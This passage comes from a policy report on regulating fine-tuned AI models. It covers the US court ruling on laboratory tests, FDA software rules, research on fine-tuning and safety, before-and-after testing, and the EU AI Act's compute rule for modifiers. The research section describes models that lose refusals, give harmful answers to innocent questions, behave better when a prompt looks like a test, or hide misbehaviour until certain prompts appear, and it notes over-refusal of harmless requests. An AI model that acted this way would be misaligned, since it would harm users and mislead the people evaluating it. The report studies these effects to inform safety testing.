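Because the FDA lacked authority, Judge Jordan did not have to consider whether its rule was reasonable. The laboratories had argued that the agency relied on poor evidence and gave too little thought to those who had come to depend on its restraint. The ruling therefore does not establish that LDTs are safe or that a legislature would be wrong to regulate them.

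The judge also did not rely on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political significance. The Justice Department had argued that the rule was too small to qualify. It would have cost private parties an average of about $1.17 billion a year, compared with hundreds of billions in recent cases on the doctrine. The judge found the statutory text clear enough without the doctrine, though he remarked in a footnote that a decision of such magnitude should rest with Congress or with an agency acting under a clear delegation. An agency that used an old consumer-protection or product-safety statute to regulate fine-tuning in every industry would have more trouble with the doctrine than the FDA did, since it could not argue that its rule affected only a small part of one sector.

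The most important omission for AI is tests with more than one maker. Judge Jordan described LDTs as tests "developed, validated, and performed by trained professionals within a single clinical laboratory", and he noted that the laboratory does not transfer its protocol. Rubrum Advising's *A Court Vacates the LDT Rule, But Questions Remain for Test Developers* points out that many tests on the market do not fit this description. A university may design a test and license it to a company's laboratory, or a laboratory may pay an outside firm for the design and do only the final checks itself. The FDA had never regarded these as true LDTs, but it mostly left them alone too.

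Rubrum Advising argues that the FDA may still have power over some laboratory-developed tests. When one organisation licenses a protocol to another, the deal looks more like the sale of a device than a service to a patient. The meaning of "single clinical laboratory" is also uncertain. A commentator quoted by BioPharma Dive asked how the phrase applies to a corporation that runs the same test at laboratories in several places.

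A model that a modifier has fine-tuned has at least two makers. In the worked example, the hospital network supplied only a tiny part of the training data and the original developer supplied the rest. The network could argue that it alone developed the finished tool and that the downloaded model was only an ingredient, like a reagent from a catalogue. That argument isn't absurd, because the judge never suggested that a laboratory must make its own chemicals. But a reagent does one narrow job in a test the laboratory designed, whereas the downloaded model could already write a discharge letter and suggest a diagnosis. In 2014 the FDA's strict definition of an LDT excluded tests whose key component came from a contracted manufacturer. By that standard, a fine-tuned model would be excluded too, and the ruling would not clearly protect the modifier.

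### Is a fine-tuned model a product or a service?

Judge Jordan distinguished a kit from an LDT on the grounds that a kit is a physical object and leaves its maker. With laboratory tests these two features usually occur together, so he never had to choose between them. An AI model, however, can leave its maker without being a physical object.

| | Is it a physical object? | Does it leave the organisation that makes or alters it? |
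|---|---|---|
| Packaged test kit | Yes | Yes |
| LDT | Only its parts are | No, only the results do |
| Fine-tuned model posted online | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuned model that one hospital runs for itself | No | No |
| Model tuned through the original developer's paid service | No | No, customers receive only its answers |

A fine-tuned model posted online resembles a product in that strangers can download and run it, and its maker has no relationship with the people it affects. It is a product if transfer is what makes something a product, but not if only physical things qualify, because model weights are digital files. The ruling gives the second reading some support. One of the cases the judge cited on the meaning of "article" was *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), in which a federal appeals court held that digital files sent over the internet were not "articles" under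 a trade statute.

A model that a hospital tunes and keeps is closer to an LDT, because doctors in one institution use it for their own patients, who receive only its advice. But the comparison with the radiologist does not help the hospital much. The radiologist's service is to read the image and form an opinion. In the hospital network, the clinician who reads and approves the draft does that, and the model is more like the X-ray machine. The FDA's distinction between design and performance is also stronger for a model than it was for a test. Fine-tuning fixes the weights before the model is used, and every later answer uses those same weights, with no technician whose skill might affect the result.

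The paid training service is both a service and a product, since the developer sells the training and the training creates a distinct set of weights. A law that forced a choice between "product" and "service" would therefore treat the same alteration differently depending on whose computers ran it, which has no obvious connection with how dangerous the altered model is.

### Software that hospitals build for themselves

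The FDA has kept regulating medical software since the ruling. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including some that supports clinicians' decisions. The exclusion depends on what the software does and who uses it, not on whether a hospital or a software company wrote it. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance the FDA issued in January 2026, explains which functions the agency thinks are excluded and confirms that its existing policies apply to the rest.

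Two of the criteria would matter to the hospital network. First, the software must support a health professional's decision or offer recommendations. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) reports that, under both the 2022 guidance and its 2026 replacement, software fails this test if it gives "a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive". Second, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the software must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that nobody relies mainly on the software. A draft that names one dose without reasons would probably fail both tests. Listing the options, with the kidney results and dosing tables behind each, would give the software a better chance of staying outside the definition.

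If the software is a device, the network is probably its manufacturer. *Christine Bump and Shannon Bennet on AI meets LDT* (2025), a blog's summary of a webinar for laboratory staff, reports the speakers' advice that a laboratory carries the regulatory burden for AI software it builds. The vendor usually carries the burden for software the laboratory buys, unless the laboratory modifies the tool or helps to develop it. This is specialists' advice and not an FDA ruling, but it is consistent with the FDA's practice elsewhere. *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* (Thompson and Snyder, 2023) lists hospitals' reprocessing of single-use devices, which also involves altering another company's product, among the healthcare provider activities that the FDA regulates. The exemption for practitioners would not help the network, because the FDA applies it to individual professionals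 and not to the corporations that employ them. A doctor who tuned a model for their own patients might qualify.

A hospital might try to use the ruling to escape FDA regulation of its software. Bradley and colleagues ask whether the FDA may have to reconsider its position on software-only products, and Papagiannopoulos thinks litigants could use the judge's reasoning to challenge regulation of decision-support tools. Bump argued in the webinar that the ruling cannot remove the FDA's authority over software, because that authority does not rest only on the definition the judge interpreted.

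Bump's argument is somewhat stronger. The definition of a device now ends with a sentence excluding the software functions Congress removed in 2016, which would be odd if the definition had never covered software. The FDA lost with a similar argument about laboratories, but that argument rested partly on an exemption in the agency's own regulations, whereas Congress wrote the software exclusion. However, Congress never added "software" to the definition's list of articles, so a judge who thinks a device must be physical would still have some support in the text.

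Meanwhile, the FDA is acting as though the question were settled. McGuireWoods reports that in June 2026 the agency cleared a product that its maker, UpDoc, describes as the first device software to use large language models that communicate with patients. Hogan Lovells' *LDTs, IVDs, RUOs, reagents, collection kits, and analytical software* also describes growing FDA attention to software that analyses diagnostic data. The agency could still become more cautious. RAPS's *FDA's LDT oversight faces an uncertain future* quotes Kadakia and colleagues, who see a risk that the ruling will discourage the FDA from acting early on new technology and encourage companies to challenge its existing rules.

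All of this applies only to medical software. A general-purpose model becomes a device when someone intends it for diagnosis or treatment. In the worked example, the hospital network, not the original developer, intended it for that use. Device law does not cover a bank that fine-tunes the same model.

### What a legislator should write down

A legislature that wants to regulate modified models can name what it regulates in a new law, whereas the FDA had to defend its rule with a list of nouns that dates largely from 1938. For fine-tuning, the law would name a model's weights and any altered version of them, however they are stored or supplied. The definition should state that it covers models an organisation uses only internally and models that customers reach over the internet. Otherwise modifiers will argue, as the laboratories did, that they have distributed nothing.

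A definition that covers only changes to a model's weights may be too narrow, since a modifier can also change what a model does by connecting it to databases and tools. If the legislature wants to cover these combinations, it should define an AI system as well as a model, and state that the law covers assembling a system even if others made every part. The FDA tried to fill a similar gap with the phrase "test system", but the judge rejected the attempt.

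The law should then say who has duties. It should name the original developer and the modifier separately, and allow for several modifiers in succession. For a paid fine-tuning service, it should specify whether the modifier is the customer who chose the data, the developer who ran the training, or both. If it exempts professionals who adapt a model for their own practice, it should say whether their employers are also exempt. It should also cover organisations that already answer to another regulator, such as hospitals and banks. The simplest approach is to add the new duties to their existing ones. If a legislature prefers to leave hospitals to their health regulator, it should give that regulator the power and staff to examine models.

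Finally, the law should expressly empower an agency to decide by rule which modifications create duties, and to revise those rules as techniques change. *Loper Bright* allows this, because courts must still respect discretion that a statute clearly grants, even though they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear one. The grant should mention modification explicitly, because a power over "developers" would leave a court to decide whether a hospital that fine-tuned a model once is a developer.

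The same provision should set a starting date and specify how the law treats models modified before then. The FDA handled existing tests through a policy it could withdraw at any time, and Judge Jordan counted that against the agency. If lawmakers want to exempt models modified before the starting date, the statute should make them lawful.

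## Testing what fine-tuning does to a model's safety

An agency deciding which modifications create duties needs to know how often fine-tuning damages a model's safety, and whether a modifier could find the damage before it hurts anyone. Since 2023, researchers have studied this mostly by giving a model the same dangerous requests before and after fine-tuning. They have found large effects even from fine-tuning on harmless data, but results for one model don't reliably predict results for another.

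### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning rewards a model only for matching the answers in the new dataset, so nothing penalizes it for losing the refusals that the original developer trained into it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, suggested that a model may forget earlier training as it learns something new, and that a dataset of only helpful answers might teach compliance at the expense of caution.

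Later research reviewed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) suggests that safety training is also shallow, in that it works mainly on the first few words of an answer and depends on a small share of the weights. If an answer opens with an apology, a refusal usually follows, so training on thousands of answers that start by helping can be enough to prevent the refusal. The paper also describes an "elasticity" effect, in which a little further training returns a model to the behavior it learned in its much larger original training.

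Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5 for harm. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama. Fine-tuning on Dolly weakened the models' safety somewhat less. Mixing examples of refusals into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate only to about 20 per cent.

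Those models are now obsolete, but the effect also appears in newer ones. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two newer small models on the same collections, leaving out anything related to safety. They repeated each training run five times and changed only the random seed, a number that determines chance details such as the order of the examples. For every combination of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models complied with substantially more of 440 unsafe requests than the original model had. The results also varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, otherwise identical training produced one model that complied with 73 per cent of the requests and another that complied with 82 per cent.

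Fraser and colleagues also trained a Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. This damaged the model's safety far less, so new content seems to cause more of the damage than the fine-tuning process itself. A hospital's discharge letters would probably count as new content, even if they are harmless.

People who want to remove a model's safeguards can also do so deliberately, with little data and at low cost.

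### Bad answers far from the training topic

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code, meaning code with security holes that an attacker could use. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money. A model trained on secure code did not behave this way.

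Emergent misalignment differs from weakened refusals in that the model can give a dangerous answer even to an innocent question. A modifier that tests only whether the model refuses dangerous requests could therefore miss it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) produced emergent misalignment in an open-weight model, then ran a standard test made up of harmful requests, which showed no strong sign of a problem.

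Insecure code is unusual training data, but training on bad advice also has this effect. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated wrong answers to questions about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers from any one subject made it broadly misaligned, and subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. When the team mixed correct and incorrect health advice, 25 per cent incorrect answers was enough to cause mild misalignment.

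Real datasets can contain a good deal of bad advice. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) used an AI model to check a collection of 100,000 medical questions and answers and rewrite 45,000 of the answers to make them safer. Wang and colleagues' wrong answers, however, were deliberately wrong. When they trained on human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the tuned model had also become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. A hospital with ordinary records should worry about this effect, but it has less reason to expect it than the experiments with invented advice might suggest.

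Researchers disagree about why the damage spreads. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, normally active in text quoting morally dubious characters, became more active after the bad training. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the damaged models made them behave better. They concluded that the original training had taught the model many characters, and that rewarding bad advice brought out the nasty ones.

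Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject that account. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how closely each of 822 test prompts resembled the training data. Prompts that were closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Format mattered as well as subject, since rewriting advice as computer code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

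Wang and colleagues could switch the behaviour on and off, which is good evidence that the feature helps cause it in GPT-4o. But Li, Dai and colleagues' result is more useful to a modifier, because it suggests where to look for damage. A hospital should test the model with questions written like its own records and requests, where any damage is likely to be greatest, as well as with questions on unrelated subjects.

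It is also unclear how common emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment and compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, to exclude the ordinary damage from fine-tuning. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open-weight models showed it in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed it in only one run.

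Fine-tuning can make smaller models unsafe too, because its effect also depends on the data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Llama model with 70 billion weights on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues cite similar rates in a model with only 14 billion.

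Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that, on average, the models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task before misalignment appeared. A modifier could often avoid the problem by stopping training earlier, although it would have to test the saved copies to know when to stop. With medical data, stopping early prevented untruthful answers from spreading in 67 per cent of cases.

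Most of this evidence comes from models some way behind the frontier. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 as the largest frontier model that outsiders could fine-tune through OpenAI's public service, which the company is now closing. Independent researchers therefore can't easily repeat these experiments on the strongest closed models.

### What happens to medical models

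The best evidence on medical fine-tuning is mixed. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, wrote 1,100 risky medical queries on subjects such as overdoses, covert poisoning and drug interactions, often phrased as a clinician or student might phrase them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, gave unsafe answers to 1.6 per cent of them. UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B, gave unsafe answers to 61.2 per cent, while two other medical versions did so for 4.8 and 23.9 per cent.

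Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. The medical models did slightly better on average, but the difference could be due to chance. Seven of the medical models broke medical ethics less often than their counterparts, including the UltraMedical models, which are from the same family that had done badly on Li, Sun and colleagues' queries.

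The two tests measure different things, since one uses requests for medical information and the other uses orders to a robot. The models' initial safety also differed. Before fine-tuning, Llama models broke medical ethics on an average of about 81 per cent of the robot instructions, so fine-tuning could not make them much worse, whereas the Llama model in the other test was almost entirely safe. Large changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average across many models.

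Other results suggest that fine-tuning can make a model less safe. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety through conversations in Japanese, a medical version of Qwen3-32B had a safety score of 4.85, against 6.40 for the original. The medical version also scored lower in a smaller pair of models. Training a model to reason at length may also make it less safe. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that two small reasoning models gave unsafe answers in 54 to 58 per cent of cases, compared with 6 to 22 per cent for ordinary small models. However, the models were not matched pairs, so the reasoning training may not explain the whole gap.

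A regulator could not tell without testing whether medical fine-tuning had made a model dangerous. Li, Sun and colleagues tested three medical versions of Llama that looked much alike, and found that one had become seriously unsafe.

### When a modification makes the model more capable

Williams and colleagues point out that a modifier can also raise risk by improving a model for a legitimate purpose, if the same ability can do harm. A model that a security firm has trained to find flaws in its clients' software can find flaws in other people's software too. Even if its refusals were intact, it would be more dangerous if an attacker used it than the model the original developer tested.

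The gains from modifying a model can be large, as the work by Davidson and others on fine-tuning and scaffolding showed. Yet the hospital network's fine-tuning used a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original model, and connecting a model to a database requires no training. The compute used for a modification is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds.

An original developer's test results may not hold for a modified model. Suppose the developer reports that its model completed four of the ten steps in a simulated cyberattack. That result applies to one set of weights, with the tools and instructions the developer gave it. If a modifier adds better tools, the model might complete all ten steps, as some models did with the scaffolding from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic. The developer can allow for this by testing with its own good tools and leaving a margin for later improvements,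 but it can't anticipate every tool or fine-tuning dataset.

When a model stops refusing dangerous requests, the effect on potential victims can be much the same as if it had gained a new ability. If the developer tested a version that refused most of these requests, it may have learned little about what the model could do if it complied. Li, Sun and colleagues found concrete harmful instructions that someone could follow in 1.5 per cent of answers from the general-purpose Llama model and 47.5 per cent of answers from UltraMedical. The difference probably reflects both lost refusals and added medical knowledge.

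A drug database would help the hospital network's model adjust a dose for a patient with failing kidneys, but it would also make the model's answers more precise if someone asked how to harm that patient. The network can test for this itself because its doctors can recognize a dangerous answer. Most hospitals would need the original developer or an outside specialist to help them test whether the model assists with weapons or cyberattacks.

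### A before-and-after test

A modifier can check for most of this damage by running the original and modified models on the same prompts and comparing the results. Laboratories did something similar before they ran throat swabs on kits cleared for urine. They had to check only whether the kit still detected the infection, but fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on any subject, so the modifier has to decide what to look for.

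Whoever fine-tunes a model should choose the test prompts before training starts, keep them out of the training data and write down what result would stop the release. Otherwise they will be tempted to drop the questions that make their model look bad. Even when researchers are careful, the choice of questions can change the result a great deal. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions picked to show interesting behaviour, but 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

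The modifier should then test both versions the way its staff or customers will use the modified one, with the same standing instructions, databases, filters and settings. These settings include temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Fraser and colleagues' Llama models were more harmful on average at a higher temperature, so a test at zero could make a model look safer than it will be in use. If the modifier has added tools, it should also test the original model without them to see what effect they have.

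| What to compare | Prompts to use | Possible sign of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Requests that both versions should refuse | The modified version refuses fewer |
| Harmful answers | Ordinary questions, both close to the training data and far from it | More dangerous or dishonest answers, or missing warnings |
| Task accuracy | Past cases with known good answers | More mistakes, which may mean the model has become worse at everything |
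| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones | The modified version refuses more |

The modifier should report results separately for each kind of misbehaviour. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. It also checks whether the model can still give coherent answers, since incoherent ones can look like misalignment. A hospital could start with EMERGE and add its own clinical questions.

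The test should measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, because a model can appear safe by refusing too much. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each of their harmful instructions as a harmless one of similar length and structure. They then added a short reminder to the least safe models' prompts, telling them to behave responsibly. One small medical model refused 7 per cent of the harmless instructions without the reminder and 96 per cent with it, yet even with the reminder it broke medical ethics on most of the harmful ones.

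The modifier also has to count missing answers. In the tests of reasoning models, one model had a fairly low rate of unsafe answers, but one set of results contained only 64 per cent of its answers. If the missing answers were unsafe more often than the rest, the low rate would be misleading.

Finally, the modifier should repeat the test whenever it retrains the model or moves to a new version of the base model. Fraser and colleagues found that even retraining on identical data can change the score. Newer base models tended to be safer in Nakao and Takemoto's tests, but on Li, Sun and colleagues' medical queries, unsafe answers rose from 0.2 per cent with GPT-5.3 to 4.1 per cent with the later GPT-5.5. A better-behaved base model may also deteriorate more in fine-tuning. Among the models Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code, those that started out best behaved deteriorated most.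 Some developers are working on safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning, but a modifier would still have to check that they worked.

### How many prompts are enough

Suppose the hospital network tests its modified model on 300 past cases in which a standard dose would have been dangerous, and every draft includes the right warning. This is encouraging, but the model may still sometimes omit the warning. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, there would be about a 5 per cent chance (0.99^300) of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials. So the network can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, after n independent trials with no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. If the network drafts advice for 20,000 such patients a year, a 1 per cent failure rate would mean 200 missing warnings a year.

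It takes more prompts to show that fine-tuning has made a model worse, because both versions may fail occasionally. Suppose the original fails on 1 per cent of prompts and the modified version on 3 per cent. The network wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, known as 80 per cent power, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is none. The usual approximation for the number of prompts per version is:

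n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 764

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen false-alarm risk and power. A slightly more exact formula gives about 770 prompts. With 300 prompts, the network would expect about three failures from the original and nine from the modified version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. If both versions answer the same prompts, the network can look only at those where one version fails and the other does not. In the most favourable case, where the modified version fails on every prompt the original failed and on some others, about 390 prompts would be enough. The network can't know beforehand how much the failures will overlap, so it is safer to plan for 770.

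Testing a model in more situations requires writing new prompts, not just repeating the same ones. Ten answers to each of 77 prompts make 770 answers, but they cover only 77 situations. Repetition is still useful for finding out whether a model that usually gives a warning sometimes leaves it out.

Large failures are much easier to find. On Li, Sun and colleagues' queries, UltraMedical gave unsafe answers 61.2 per cent of the time and the general-purpose model 1.6 per cent. With 20 similar queries, a tester would expect about 12 unsafe answers from UltraMedical and probably none from the general-purpose model. A small clinic that could not run 770 prompts for each kind of harm could still detect damage on this scale in an afternoon.

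### How a test can mislead

A modified model can pass a test and still misbehave in situations the test left out. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers took a version of GPT-4.1 with emergent misalignment and trained it further on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. It then gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But many of its answers were misaligned again when the researchers added instructions that made the conversation look like a programming task, as in the training that had made it misaligned.

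Rao and colleagues give another reason to distrust quick repairs. About 40 examples of good financial advice at first seemed to fix their misaligned model and even protect it from further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the repaired model again. After repairing a model, a modifier should therefore test it on the questions it failed before and on prompts that resemble the data that caused the damage, including its format.

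Few modifiers can pay people to read thousands of answers, so they usually have another AI model score them, which adds further errors. Li, Dai and colleagues compared their AI grader's scores with human scores for 200 answers and found a correlation of only 0.60. Small choices about scoring also affect the results. *Position* (2026) describes a set of answers scored from 0 to 100 for good behaviour, with 30 as the cut-off for misalignment. The misalignment rate was 27 per cent if a score of exactly 30 counted as a pass and 42 per cent if it counted as a failure.

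When a failure is rare, most of a good grader's reports of it can still be wrong. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) checked an AI grader against human judgements of 320 answers. The grader caught 85.1 per cent of the misaligned answers and correctly passed 98.9 per cent of the others. Laboratories use the same two measures, called sensitivity and specificity, to describe a diagnostic test.

Suppose the hospital network uses a grader with those error rates on 1,000 answers, of which ten are harmful. The grader would catch about 8.5 of them and wrongly flag about 11 of the 990 harmless answers. The network would see a failure rate of 1.9 per cent, and more than half of the reported failures would be false. If the true rate were 3 per cent, it would see 3.6 per cent. These errors make the difference between the two versions harder to detect, so the test would need about 1,500 prompts per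 version instead of 770. The network can avoid much of this problem by having a clinician read every flagged answer, here about 20 per thousand. The clinician should also read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many failures the grader misses.

Using the same grader for both versions cancels some of the grader's errors, but only if it errs in the same way on both. Fine-tuning on discharge letters may make a model's answers shorter and more clinical, and the grader may score that style differently even when the advice is equally safe.

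A model may also behave better when a prompt looks like a test. Test questions are often tidier and more obviously dangerous than real requests, and a model can learn to respond to those signs. The before-and-after comparison does not fully solve this problem, because fine-tuning may change how the model responds to them. The network can reduce the risk by testing the model on its own clinicians' past requests, with patients' details removed, through the same software the clinicians use. It should also have doctors review a random sample of real drafts after launch.

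## Choosing which modifications shift responsibility

A modifier needs to know before training starts whether it will be legally responsible for the result. Legislators decide this by choosing a trigger, a fact about the modification that shifts duties from the original developer to the modifier. An ideal trigger would cover every change that makes a model more dangerous and no others, and would be easy for an outsider to check, but none of the main candidates fully meets these criteria.

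| Trigger | Who can check it | How a modifier could evade it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used | The modifier, and partly whoever supplies the machines | Divide the work between companies, or do some of it in ways that don't count | Small fine-tunes that damage safety; added tools |
| Measured behaviour | Anyone who can run both versions | Choose easy prompts, or train on the test | Whatever the test leaves out |
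| Intended purpose | Regulators and customers, from advertising and instructions | Forbid a use on paper while encouraging it | Damage that leaves the purpose unchanged |
| Rebranding | Anyone | Keep the old name | Nearly all changes to the model itself |
| Removed safeguards | Anyone who can run the modified version | Hide the removal so that it appears only with certain prompts | New abilities; harmful answers to innocent questions |

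The FDA looked at purpose and design, so a laboratory that ran throat swabs on a kit cleared for urine became a manufacturer, although it had altered almost nothing. A rule based on the amount of alteration would not have covered that laboratory. The European Union uses that kind of rule for AI models and considers purpose only for the systems built from them.

### Europe's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts most duties on the "provider". For a general-purpose model, this is normally the organisation that develops the model and first supplies it in the EU under its own name. Providers must document the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although some open-source models are exempt from the documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models, must also test the models, reduce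 the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations).

The Act does not specify when a modifier becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

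If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the European Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The Commission generally regards a model that can produce language as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP.

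The fixed threshold can be much stricter than the one based on the original model's actual training compute. Suppose a developer trained a model with 5×10^26 FLOP. A modifier who knew this could use about 1.7×10^26 FLOP before becoming a provider. If the developer kept the figure secret and the modifier could not estimate it, the modifier would become a provider at 3.3×10^24 FLOP, about one-fiftieth as much.

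A modifier that crosses the threshold generally takes on duties only for its own modification. It adds the changes and the new training data to the existing documentation, and its copyright policy and data summary cover only the new data. If the original model has systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified model has it too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the safety duties. The Commission does not limit those duties to the modification, which makes sense because nobody can test a fine-tuned model's safety by looking only at what fine-tuning added.

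Keeping the model in-house would not necessarily avoid responsibility for it. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a service for other people or affects people's rights. A hospital that used the model to advise patients would probably meet both conditions. The American laboratories' argument that they had distributed nothing would be much weaker under this rule. The boundary is still unclear. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a model used in a back office may gradually become essential to a service for customers. Schnurr wrote the paper for a think-tank series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

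The European Commission adds in a footnote that, for paid fine-tuning services, control over the weights may help determine who made the modification. If the hospital network used such a service, the original developer might therefore count as the modifier. The developer's existing duties would then continue, because the Commission treats a provider's own later changes as part of the same model's lifecycle.

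### The calculation for the hospital network

The guidelines give a common approximation for the compute needed to train a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six stands for the operations each parameter needs per token, roughly two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. For the hospital network's model, with 100 billion active parameters, 30 trillion original tokens and 200 million new ones, this gives:

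- Original training: 6 × 10^11 × 3×10^13 = 1.8×10^25 FLOP
- One-third line: 6×10^24 FLOP
- Fine-tuning: 6 × 10^11 × 2×10^8 = 1.2×10^20 FLOP

The original model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, so the Act presumes that it has systemic risk. The network's fine-tuning used 1/50,000 of the compute that would shift responsibility to the network. To reach that threshold, it would have to train on 10 trillion tokens, or go through its own records 50,000 times. The fixed threshold for modifiers who don't know the original model's compute is also far higher, at about 28,000 times what the network used.

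The number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so in practice the rule compares amounts of training data. The European Commission chose a relative threshold because the same data takes more compute on a larger model, and it wanted to treat all model sizes equally. But the threshold also rises with the amount of data the original developer used, which has odd results. A company could add 3×10^25 FLOP of training to a model that originally took 10^26 FLOP and not become its provider. If the company had used half of that added compute to train a new model, the Act would have presumed systemic risk.

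### Why the line is so high

The European Commission chose a compute threshold partly for simplicity, since many organisations have to work out whether they are providers and most can estimate compute as a single number. It concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. The Commission also wanted to spare most modifiers the regulatory burden. In its published FAQ, it describes the threshold as high and says that the "vast majority" of developers will be able to build on existing models without excessive regulation. It expects few modifications to exceed the threshold now, but more to do so as modifiers use more compute.

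The remaining reasons are that a very large modification probably uses enough new data to matter for copyright and documentation, and that the provider of an original model with systemic risk cannot reasonably foresee how so much extra training will change that risk. This last reason seems to rest on the assumption that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and deal with them in its own risk assessment.

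That assumption is reasonable for capabilities, which often grow with training, but much less so for safety, which even a small fine-tune can damage. If the hospital network's fine-tuning removes a warning about kidney failure, the network has no duty under the rules for general-purpose models to check for the loss. The original developer has a general duty under those rules to assess systemic risks, but it has never seen the network's records and may not know the network exists.

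The European Commission could still act against a modification that used little compute but had large effects. The legal test is significant change, and compute is only an indicator of it, so a modifier who removed an advanced model's refusals might have significantly changed its systemic risk. However, the Commission says in its published answers that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute, and a modifier could reasonably rely on that. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final answer.

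In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended much of the AI Act but did not change this rule on who counts as the provider of a modified general-purpose model. Schnurr was still citing the guidelines in June. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

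Checking compute is also difficult. The modifier makes the estimate, and the European Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent. A company that rents out the machines knows how long they ran but not necessarily what they did. Some work doesn't count towards the total for a systemic-risk model, including training a separate "teacher" model whose answers the modifier then uses as training data. The Commission also doesn't explain how to add up the work of successive modifiers who each stay just under the threshold. These loopholes matter little while almost nobody comes near the one-third threshold, but they would matter more if it were much lower.

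### California's fixed threshold

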